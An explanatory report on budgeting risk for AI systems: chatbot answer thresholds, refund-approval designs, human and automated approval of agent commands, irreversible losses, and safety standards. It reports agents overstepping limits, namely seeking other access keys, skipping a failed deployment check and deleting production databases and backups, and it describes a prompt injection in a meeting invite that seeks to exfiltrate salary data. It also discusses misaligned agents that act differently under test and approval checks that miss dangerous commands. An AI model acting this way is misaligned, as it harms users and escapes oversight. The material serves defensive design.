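Gooen adds two safeguards for this category. *Tripwires* raise an alarm at events that should never occur in normal use, such as a request for another customer's address. *Rate limits* cap how many requests or actions the system accepts in a given time, which makes it harder to make 300 attempts quickly. Stanford rates customer service chatbots as moderate risk and requires accuracy tests, a way for users to give feedback and a way to reach a person. Agents that deal with outsiders must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, and they need content filters, continuous monitoring and a named person on call.

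The person on call matters because of the volume of conversations. At a million a month, a fault that affects 0.5% of them harms about 167 customers a day. If it starts on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, it will have affected over 400.

### Answering only some questions

With *selective answering*, a chatbot answers only when it is likely to be right. Abbas and colleagues list what it can do otherwise: ask for missing information, look for another source, call a stronger model, use ordinary software or pass the case to a person.

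The system gives each request *x* an uncertainty score *u*(*x*) and answers only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. *Coverage* is the share of requests it answers, Pr(*u*(*x*) ≤ τ). *Selective risk* is the average loss among those answers, which is their error rate if every error counts the same. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage. It also reduces the error rate if wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty scores.

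One way to get a score is to generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning. If the model gives five different return deadlines, that suggests it is guessing. Asking the model how confident it is may work less well, because its stated confidence may not match its accuracy.

Here is an invented example with a million questions, in which passing a question to staff costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $100.

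| Threshold | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers | Passed to staff | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600,000 | 0.5% | 3,000 | 400,000 | $2.3 million |
| Medium | 850,000 | 1% | 8,500 | 150,000 | $1.6 million |
| None | 1,000,000 | 4% | 40,000 | 0 | $4 million |

The medium threshold is the cheapest, although it allows nearly three times as many errors as the strict one. Moving from strict to medium adds 250,000 answers, of which 2.2% are wrong. The average loss is $2.20 per added answer, which is less than the $5 it costs to involve staff. Removing the threshold adds another 150,000 answers, but 21% of those are wrong, for an average loss of $21 each.

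The table assumes that staff make no mistakes and that the $100 includes the customer's losses as well as the company's. It leaves out the time customers spend waiting for a person. Abbas and colleagues point out that when a system declines to answer, the user often has to do the work. A chatbot that replies "please consult our website" may look cheap only because the company doesn't pay for its customers' time.

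### Conformal risk control

To choose a threshold, the company has to predict the error rate from past cases. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for doing this with a guarantee. The company first decides what share of conversations, α, may end in a wrong answer. It then takes *n* past conversations for which staff have established the right answers, and counts the wrong answers *W* that the chatbot would have given at each threshold. It chooses the loosest threshold at which:

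(*W* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 past conversations and a limit of 1%, *W* can be at most 9. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next conversation also going wrong. If that conversation resembles the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 conversations. At most 10 of those went wrong, so the chance that the next one does is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its uncertainty score is poor. A poor score only means that the chatbot must pass more questions to staff to stay within the limit. However, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 past cases. With fewer, even a perfect record cannot satisfy the formula, and the chatbot would have to pass every question to staff.

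The limit is a share of all conversations, including those the chatbot passes to staff. If the chatbot answers 85% of conversations and gives a wrong answer in 1% of all conversations, about 1.2% of its answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average, so one group of customers may have a much higher error rate than the rest.

The guarantee's main weakness is that it assumes future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose the shop launches a new product that soon accounts for 10% of conversations, and the chatbot gets 15% of those wrong. Even if the error rate for everything else stays at 1%, the overall rate rises to 2.4%. Attackers are a worse problem because they look for inputs unlike those the company has tested. The company should keep checking a random sample of new conversations and set the threshold again when products or policies change. It should not rely on the guarantee to stop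 attacks.

### Drafting a refund and paying it

An assistant's authority to act should be separate from its ability to write. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a support assistant might draft an explanation of a refund but not issue the money without a separate check. But if the assistant sends the customer a draft that says "we will refund you $400", it has made a promise even if it cannot make a payment. Safer software would let the assistant explain the policy and collect the details, and would send the customer a confirmation only after the refund had passed the check.

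Gooen uses such an assistant as a worked example in the Delegation Risk Framework's decision guide. A wrong refund costs about $100 on average. Two different models, both trained for this narrow task, must agree before the company pays. The system pays small refunds automatically and logs them, and a person approves large ones.

The benefit of the second model depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose there are 10,000 requests a month, 8,000 valid and 2,000 invalid, and each model misjudges 5% of each kind.

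| Arrangement | Invalid refunds paid | Valid refunds refused | Cases for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Refuse unless both models approve | 5 | 780 | 0 |
| Staff decide when the models disagree | 5 | 20 | 950 |
| Same, but the models share half their errors | 50 | 200 | 500 |

The first three rows assume that the models' errors are independent, and the last two assume that staff decide correctly. Refusing every request on which the models disagree saves the company $9,500 in wrong refunds, but it also turns away another 380 customers who deserved their money. This looks like an improvement if the company counts only its own losses. Sending these requests to staff costs $4,750 at $5 each and avoids nearly all wrong refunds and wrong refusals. Even if the models share half their errors, 500 reviews for $2,500 prevent 50 wrong refunds and 200 wrong refusals.

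How much harm a wrong refund does depends on whose losses are counted. If a company refunds $100 by mistake, it loses the money but the customer gains it. Abbas and colleagues argue that such a transfer should be counted only for the net harm it does, and that customers' losses should be counted too. On that view, refusing a valid refund may be the more serious error, because the customer has to spend time getting the money back or never gets it.

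The earlier rule for human review gives a threshold for "large" refunds. With one model, about 1.3% of approved refunds are invalid. If a review costs $5 and catches 90% of those, it pays for itself on refunds above about $430. With two models that share half their errors, the threshold rises to about $830, close to Gooen's general limit of $1,000. If the models' errors were fully independent, it would be about $8,000, but few companies could safely assume independence.

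These thresholds assume honest customers. Someone who discovers that the system automatically pays anything under $400 can ask for $399 many times. Ordinary software should therefore confirm that the order exists and that the customer paid for it and has not already received a refund. A daily cap on total automatic refunds also limits losses. With a cap of $2,000, a three-day attack costs at most $6,000, however well the attacker persuades the models.

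Gooen treats a refund as reversible, but recovering one is harder than restoring a file because the customer may have spent the money or may dispute the charge. The daily cap is more reliable because it applies before the money is sent.

Under Gooen's short test, this assistant would be high-risk because it can take real-world actions, so it would need human review and *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The worked example, which allows automatic small refunds, is more proportionate. Formal verification could still help with the simple checks on orders and amounts, but nobody can fully specify every reason a customer might want a refund.

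### When safeguards cost too much

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 99% of harmful conversations but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, the filter stops 990 harmful ones and blocks 9,990 harmless ones, or about ten for every harmful one it stops. If each wrongful block costs a customer $5 in time and annoyance, the filter is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful conversation prevents more than about $50 of damage on average. The theft of personal data easily causes that much damage, but a rude joke may not.

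Needless escalation is similarly wasteful. If an error costs four times as much as a review, acting on a prediction that is 90% likely to be right costs an average of 0.4 reviews. Referring it to a person costs a whole review, or 2.5 times as much. Some of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested tended to refer such predictions.

Internal checks can also take more time than they save. In the Macabacus survey that Randall describes, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before they went to a client. At $100 an hour, that is $50 or more each time. This expense is easy to justify for a client's financial model but hard to justify for a summary of a team meeting.

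A complete ban avoids these problems only if people obey it. Judge Neals prohibited generative AI for legal research and drafting, and the intern's law school also had a strict policy. The intern used ChatGPT anyway and told nobody, so the reviewers had no warning that the research might contain invented cases. Neals had given the ban only verbally and has since put it in writing. A written rule may help, but staff who have an approved tool with a log are probably less likely to hide what they use.

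### What a risk budget adds

For an internal tool that meets all five conditions, a numerical risk budget adds very little, because the company would choose the same read-only account whatever the figure. An estimate is useful if the company must decide whether to buy a better search tool, or if many small tools depend on the same model. A tool that fails one of the conditions needs a proper assessment, whatever its budget.

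For a customer-facing product, a company can use a budget to set the threshold for answering. If a wrong answer costs $20 on average and the company will accept a loss of $200,000 a month, it can allow 10,000 wrong answers in a million monthly conversations. Conformal risk control can then use that 1% limit to set the threshold. To check whether the product is keeping to the budget, staff can review a random sample of conversations. If they find 20 wrong answers in 2,000 conversations, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. That range is too wide to show that the product is within its limit, but a larger sample would narrow it at a modest cost.

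This supports Gooen's view that budgets are worth more for customer-facing products than for low-stakes internal tools, at least for errors common enough to measure. A sample of 2,000 conversations will probably not include a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a customer in distress, so the company needs a hard limit for that harm and should send conversations with distressed customers to a trained person from the start.

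## Autonomous systems: human approval and irreversible actions

Gooen argues for budgeting risk in autonomous systems because people oversee so few of the systems' actions. Under his quick rule, a person must approve any action that nobody can reverse within an hour. But approval is a strict safeguard only if people refuse the dangerous actions, and in one large test they rarely did.

### Many small steps

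*Autonomy* is the amount an agent does between human checks, which Nagaraj and Lee count in steps. An agent that asks before every command has an autonomy of one step, while an agent that works unattended overnight may take 500. If each step has a 0.1% chance of harm, the earlier formula for repeated actions gives the overnight agent a 39% chance of doing some harm before the next check, against 0.1% for the agent that always asks. Longer gaps between checks can also make the harm larger. An agent that corrupts one customer record a minute will have corrupted 60 by the time an hourly check finds the fault, or 1,440 if the check is daily.

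Later steps also depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a server is unused and deletes the server's data two hours later. Anyone who saw only the deletion would take it for a routine clean-up.

An unattended agent also has to get past obstacles without help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. In one, the agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys. In another, a deployment failed a check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Both steps were small and looked like ordinary problem-solving, but they went beyond what the user had authorised.

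A series of permitted steps can add up to something an agent should not do. An HR assistant might have access to calendars, the staff directory and the list of cancelled door passes, which together could reveal who is about to lose their job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent may use to what its task requires. A check on each tool call would miss the problem, and a person who approved the calls one at a time might miss it too.

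### How often people catch a dangerous command

Claude Code used to require the user's approval before running most commands. Since August 2026, it has instead used an automated check by default on many subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

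The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat.

Anthropic's head-to-head figures also show how much the two checks overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or 5%. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

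Data from real use gives some support to the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though this proves little because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. More worryingly, many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

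Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions that used the automated check, 2.4% did.

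This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode, because they are shares of flagged sessions.

### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic makes the automated check and benefits if customers trust it. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read a prompt more carefully. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a careful engineer, though it may be about right for someone clicking through prompts to finish a job.

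The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably helped the automated check. Anthropic had earlier tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. An independent test on ambiguous tasks found a much higher miss rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

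Part of the miss rate is a deliberate trade for fewer blocks of harmless actions. The check has two stages, a fast filter and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower review cut needless blocks to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%. For an agent that sends 2,000 harmless actions a day to the check, the review reduces needless blocks from 170 to 8.

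Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is compatible with the experiment, because an engineer carefully examining one important change is doing a different job from a tester answering the sixtieth prompt of the day. The experiment gives good reason to distrust routine approval, but it did not test careful review.

### What an inattentive reviewer is worth

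By the earlier rule, *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, human review pays when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost. With the same 2% error rate and $5 review as before, lower catch rates change the result considerably:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 90% (earlier assumption) | $278 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $1,471 |
| 13.6% (average in the experiment) | $1,838 |
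| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $5,000 |

If an error costs $500, a review at the average catch rate prevents $1.36 of loss, so the company should not pay $5 for the review.

A quick click takes perhaps ten cents of a developer's time, much less than $5, so it can pay for itself even at a low catch rate, but it leaves most of the risk in place. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, an expected loss of $100. An inattentive reviewer who catches 13.6% of such errors leaves $86 of it. The automated check alone leaves $11, and adding the inattentive reviewer saves another 57 cents. A careful reviewer who caught 90% of what the automated check missed would save $9.90, more than the $5 cost of the review.

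### Keeping reviewers attentive

Careful review takes time, so a company can do it for only a small share of an agent's actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the agents produce more work than that, the company should slow them down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Otherwise the reviewers will probably work faster and catch fewer problems.

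Suppose a careful review takes three minutes and a person can review for four hours a day, which allows 80 reviews. One busy agent may take 2,000 actions a day. If 0.8% of those are irreversible, the share that Anthropic found in its study of tool calls, only 16 need careful review, and one person can cover five such agents. Software can handle the rest. This works only if the software sorts the actions correctly, because a person never sees an irreversible action that the software has labelled as safe.

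Reid and colleagues also suggest testing the reviewers by slipping known bad actions into the queue and counting how many they catch. Twenty are easily enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 14%, but not from one who catches 80%. The company should run the test at the normal workload, because the experiment suggests a fresh reviewer will do better than a tired one.

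Surapani and colleagues argue that an approval request should show the operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that led the agent to request it, because a bare "allow this action?" hides what the person is agreeing to. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. Ordinary software refuses the request because the task didn't include reading salary data or sending email. The user then sees what was refused and why, and can confirm the refusal or allow the action once. The email stays unsent if the user does neither.

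Claude Code's users also seem to examine some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger. Still, one plan is probably easier to judge than the 50 commands that carry it out, as long as something checks that the commands match the plan.

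### When nobody can undo the harm

Even careful reviewers miss some actions, and this matters most when nobody can repair the damage. Nagaraj and Lee argue that against irreversible harm, detection and recovery cannot replace prevention, however much an organisation spends on them:

1. An agent's possible losses have a recoverable part and an irreversible part.
2. More review and better ways to undo mistakes can shrink the recoverable part almost to zero.
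3. Neither affects the irreversible part. Only prevention does, by making the action impossible.
4. If the irreversible part alone is above the organisation's limit, no amount of review or recovery can bring the total below it.

They measure loss by expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. If an irreversible event costs at least θ and occurs in a share *p* of sessions, where *p* is at most 1%, this average is at least θ × *p* / 0.01. With their illustrative figures of $50,000 and 0.59%, the lower bound is nearly $30,000, compared with a limit of $2,500. The average in their simulation was about $148,000, because most irreversible events cost more than θ. An organisation can calculate the lower bound before it builds the agent.

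The argument depends mostly on the third premise. This premise is true by definition for recovery, since nobody can undo an irreversible action, but Nagaraj and Lee openly assume that review cannot intercept one. Given that assumption, it follows almost immediately that review cannot help, and the mathematics mainly adds how much loss remains.

The assumption is reasonable for someone watching a log, because they could not have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but it is false for an approval step that holds the action until a person answers. Nagaraj and Lee accept that if review blocks the action with probability *q*, the remaining loss falls to 1 − *q* of its original size, and prevention becomes partly replaceable.

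We can apply the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment to this weaker version. An approval step that stops 13.6% of irreversible actions reduces the $148,000 to about $128,000, and a check that stops 89% reduces it to about $16,000. Meeting the $2,500 limit would require stopping 98.3%, and neither the testers nor the automated check came close to that. The case for prevention therefore holds without the assumption, at least with these figures. But it is no longer a universal rule, because the automated check would be enough for an organisation that could accept $20,000.

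Prevention here means either denying the agent the permission or requiring the action to go through a separate system with its own authorisation. This is also hard to do perfectly. For example, removing an agent's permission to delete a database does not help if the code it works on contains a key that allows the deletion.

### Two deleted databases

That is roughly what happened at PocketOS in April 2026. According to Smith, the agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. In the case that Antipov reported in July, an agent running Claude Opus 5 with unlimited permissions destroyed the other database.

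| | PocketOS | July case |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A key from the code that could delete the database and its backups | Unlimited permissions |
| Loss | The production database | The production database |
| Recovery | The agent had deleted the backups too | Backups restored only part of the data |
| Cheap safeguard | Backups under a separate account that the key cannot reach | A password that works only on the test database |

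The safeguard for PocketOS would have left the company with backups to restore, though it would not have stopped the deletion. Keeping powerful keys out of the code would probably have prevented the deletion. In the July case, if the agent's password had worked only on the test database, its mistake about which database it was using would have produced an error message.

It is less clear that human approval would have saved the second database, because a developer who also believed the agent was working on the test database would have had no reason to refuse. Approval works best when the reviewer knows something the agent has missed, whereas a restricted password works even if everyone involved is mistaken.

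Both accounts come from press and blog reports, which can be wrong about causes. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* seems to describe the loss of a season that TV4 blamed on human error. Reid and colleagues add that companies rarely publish failures they contained, so the public record consists mostly of dramatic cases. The two database deletions can show which safeguards were missing, but not how often agents cause such losses.

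### Graduated autonomy

With *graduated autonomy*, an agent starts under close supervision and gains freedom as it builds a good record. A company might require approval for every server restart for the first month and then let the agent restart servers without approval. The company should grant this freedom separately for each kind of action, since a good record with restarts is little evidence that the agent will handle deletions well.

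If an agent has taken *n* similar actions without an error, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. We can calculate how long a record the company needs before it stops reviewing by combining this bound with the rule for when a $5 review pays, assuming a careful reviewer catches 90% of errors.

| Cost of an error | Review stops paying when the error rate is below | Actions needed without an error |
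|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.1% | 270 |
| $10,000 | 0.056% | 5,400 |
| $1 million | 0.00056% | 540,000 |

Graduated autonomy is therefore practical for frequent actions with modest consequences. An agent could complete 270 restarts in a few months, but hardly any company will watch an agent make 540,000 decisions worth a million dollars each. For decisions that large, the company needs to keep reviewing them carefully or remove the agent's permission to make them.

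The record may also become irrelevant when the model changes. Nagaraj and Lee treat a new model version as a reason to validate the agent again. A company that updates its model every two months may never collect 5,400 relevant actions for one version, unless it assumes that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one.

Autonomy should also be easy to withdraw. Claude Code returns the agent to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks suggest that something unusual is happening, so it is a good time to involve a person.

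Reid and colleagues compare this approach to employing an apprentice, but point out that an AI, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held answerable for its actions. A person at the company must remain responsible for each increase in the agent's freedom.

### How much discretion to give an agent of unknown alignment

A good record under supervision is also weak evidence if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. An agent is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with those of the people who deploy it. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask in *Friend or Foe* how much discretion to give an AI when nobody knows whether it is misaligned.

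In one model, an AI chooses which patients receive a treatment. A treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment works and −1 if it does not, and an untreated patient counts as 0. An aligned AI chooses the patients most likely to benefit, while a misaligned AI chooses those least likely to. The designer knows only what share of patients would benefit, say 4/9, but can set how many patients the AI treats and limit the information it receives about them.

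Suppose the AI has full information and must treat 4/9 of the patients. Its average score is +4/9 in the best case, where it treats exactly those who benefit, and −4/9 in the worst case, where it treats only patients who do not. Halving the number of treatments halves both figures, so with full information, limiting treatments reduces the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same amount.

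Limiting the information can do better. Suppose the AI can still identify patients who will certainly benefit, but cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third would. If it treats one patient in six, the best case is +1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the possible benefit is three times the possible harm. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would not use the AI with full information, but would use it here:

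(3/8 × 1/6) − (5/8 × 1/18) = 1/36

Fudenberg and Liang also find that the designer should rely on the AI first where the known probability that a patient would benefit is closest to the point at which treatment breaks even, which is 1/2 in this model. In their example, 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients in three age groups would benefit. A designer who became steadily more cautious would stop using the AI in the 1/10 group first, then in the 7/10 group, and last in the 4/9 group. Where only a tenth of patients would benefit, treating nobody is already a good decision, and limits on information give less protection against a misaligned AI.

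The model fits decisions such as loan approvals better than it fits a coding agent. It covers a single round of yes-or-no choices by an AI that is either perfectly aligned or completely hostile. It also assumes that the designer knows how informative the data is, which may be hard to know when a capable AI can infer what it was not told.

The comparison with agents is loose but still useful. Like a limit on the number of treatments, a limit of ten deletions a day makes a hostile agent less harmful but also makes a helpful one less useful. A better safeguard would let the agent delete only files that ordinary software has confirmed are backed up, so that a hostile agent could do little permanent damage and a helpful one could still do most of its work. The result also gives some support to Gooen's suggestion to tell components less about the wider system, provided the withheld information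 would help a hostile agent more than a helpful one.

### What a risk budget adds, and agents that fail together

For frequent, recoverable errors, a risk budget helps a company decide where to assign its reviewers. If an hour of review prevents $800 of mistaken payments or $180 of faulty configuration changes, the reviewers should check payments first. The company can calculate both figures from its own records.

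For irreversible actions, the most useful calculation is whether any realistic check could keep the loss within the limit. If a check would have to stop 98.3% of harmful actions to do so and the best available one stops 89%, the company should remove the system's permission to take the action or redesign the task, without waiting for a more precise estimate.

A budget for expected loss works poorly when many agents can fail together. Suppose a company has 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $1 million a year whether the agents fail independently or all together, so both cases fit within a budget of that size. If they fail independently, the company will suffer five or more losses in only about one year in 300. If one fault in a shared model affects every agent, the company will usually lose nothing, but once a century on average it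 will lose $100 million in one year.

Limiting each agent separately does not solve this. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation in their simulation from 0.55 to 0.80, no session exceeded its limit, because correlation affects how many agents fail at once and not how badly one session goes. They therefore recommend separate limits for single sessions and for all the agents together. The company in the example could cap its total loss in the worst 1% of years, which would reveal the difference between the two cases.

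Using different models reduces the danger but does not remove it. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents responding to one another can fail together even if each runs a different model. For example, if trading agents pay more attention to one another's sales when prices fall, one agent's mistake can lead the others to sell too.

If every agent depends on the same automated check, an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method against all of them.

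A company can limit these losses without estimating the correlation. It can give a new model version to five agents before the other 95, so that a fault has time to appear. It can also give groups of agents separate keys and databases. If no key reaches more than ten databases, an attacker who steals one key can use it to delete at most ten of the 100.

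## Safety-critical applications: tolerable risk and proof

A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Braking software is safety-critical, and so, less obviously, is the hospital's translation aid. The victims have usually not agreed to the risk, so the maker needs a hard limit on the probability of such harm. Regulators and engineers have decades of experience setting these limits, but showing that a system meets one is much harder, especially if the system includes a model trained on examples.

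### What makes a risk tolerable

A *tolerable risk* is one that people will live with in return for a benefit, provided someone assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time. This definition comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks of death into three bands.

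| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Change the activity or stop it, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million for anyone | Usually nothing beyond good practice |

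The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers and applies to people exposed to a risk that others impose on them. HSE calls the figures guidelines, and few activities come near the upper limits. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. HSE (2025) is republishing the framework and does not intend to change its principles, but it is reviewing its guidelines on what is reasonably practicable.

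Most of the difficult decisions fall in the middle band, where the test, as for offshore operators, is whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE traces this test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for chemical sites and has since withdrawn, was an attempt to quantify the test. The cost could equal the benefit for the smallest risks in the band, and could be up to a suggested ten times the benefit for the largest.

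Suppose a measure would last 20 years and reduce the annual risk of death for each of 100 neighbours by 2 in 100,000. On average, it would prevent 0.04 deaths. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is £66,000. The operator could refuse to spend more than that if the neighbours' risk is already close to broadly acceptable, but might have to spend £660,000 if their risk is close to unacceptable.

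HSE also has a separate limit for disasters: an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Limits on individual risk can miss such events. A faulty update that disables the brakes of 10,000 cars at once could kill many people, but if it is unlikely enough, it adds very little to anyone's average risk. A carmaker therefore needs a risk limit for the whole fleet as well as one for each person.

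### From stakes to required rigour

Engineering standards translate a tolerable risk into requirements for particular equipment. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels*, each corresponding to a range of failure rates. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists these ranges in a customer guide.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
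|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level depends on how much the equipment has to reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once in ten years and would kill a worker if nothing stopped it. Reducing that worker's risk of death to 1 in 20,000 a year requires an automatic shutdown that fails at most once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in level 3. Higher levels also require stricter methods of design, testing and review, because failures caused by software mistakes don't occur at a predictable rate, as failures from valve wear do.

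ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, starts from a list of hazards. Each hazard gets three ratings, according to the US Federal Transit Administration, which applied the standard to automated buses. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure matters. Controllability is whether the people involved could still avoid harm, and the rating is higher if they probably couldn't. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, severity and controllability go from 0 to 3, and exposure from 0 to 4.

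If no rating is 0, engineers can find the required level by adding the three together. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Here is how the ratings might work for automated braking that fails to respond to a pedestrian on a city street:

| Who could still prevent the collision | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
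|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver, who would react too late less than 1% of the time | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| A driver, who would react too late 5% of the time | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Nobody, because the car is driverless | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

The software and the pedestrian are the same in each row. The standard assumes a fit and properly trained driver, which may be too generous for someone supervising a car that rarely makes mistakes. Claude Code's testers became much worse at refusing dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and there is no obvious reason why drivers would be different.

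Braking when nothing is in the way is a hazard too, and its rating depends on the vehicle. People in a car normally wear seat belts, so they can withstand a sudden stop. The Federal Transit Administration points out that bus passengers are often standing, and hard braking can throw them to the floor. A supplier that sells the same braking software for cars and buses therefore has to rate this hazard separately for each.

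### Standards for machine-learned parts

ISO 26262 was designed to address malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or an error in the code. A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, can mistake a pedestrian for a shadow even when every component works as designed. The Federal Transit Administration notes that hazards in normal operation are outside the standard's scope. ISO (2024) has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that includes guidance on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems.

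BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, distinguishes three classes of AI software. Roughly, engineers can assess class I with existing safety methods and class II with additional ones, but they know of no adequate methods for class III. The draft covers class I directly, and class II only in combination with the specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. It allows hardware that runs class III software to have a safety level, but provides no way for the software itself to get one.

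Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's entry for the same standard (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition applies. Part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still a committee draft in April. A manufacturer that wants to put a neural network in a safety system today has guidance, but much of it is unfinished outside road vehicles.

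### A risk budget for emergency braking

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a risk budget for a camera system that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking. They borrow the limit from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). They then divide this limit among the conditions the camera will meet:

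Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ 10⁻⁹

εᵢ is a condition, P(failure | εᵢ) is the failure rate in that condition, and ωᵢ is its exposure weight, meaning how often the car encounters it. Levy and Perl use three conditions: glare, a scratched or dirty lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. They give a weight of 1 to noise, which is always present, and no figures for the others. With invented figures, the budget could look like this:

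| Condition | Share of driving time | Permitted failures per hour in that condition | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% |
| Damaged lens | 0.1% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 30% |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 30% |

The camera is allowed to fail 1,000 times as often with a damaged lens as with noise, because damaged lenses are rare. Engineers can use these limits to see which conditions need more training data. But anyone who keeps driving with a scratched lens is at much higher risk than the average, so the car should detect the damage and alert the driver.

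The sum can miss combinations of conditions. If glare and lens damage occur independently, they coincide in 0.005% of driving time. Sunlight scattering off a scratched lens could easily be worse than either problem alone. If the camera failed once in 10,000 hours when both were present, the combination would add 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the total, which is five times the whole budget.

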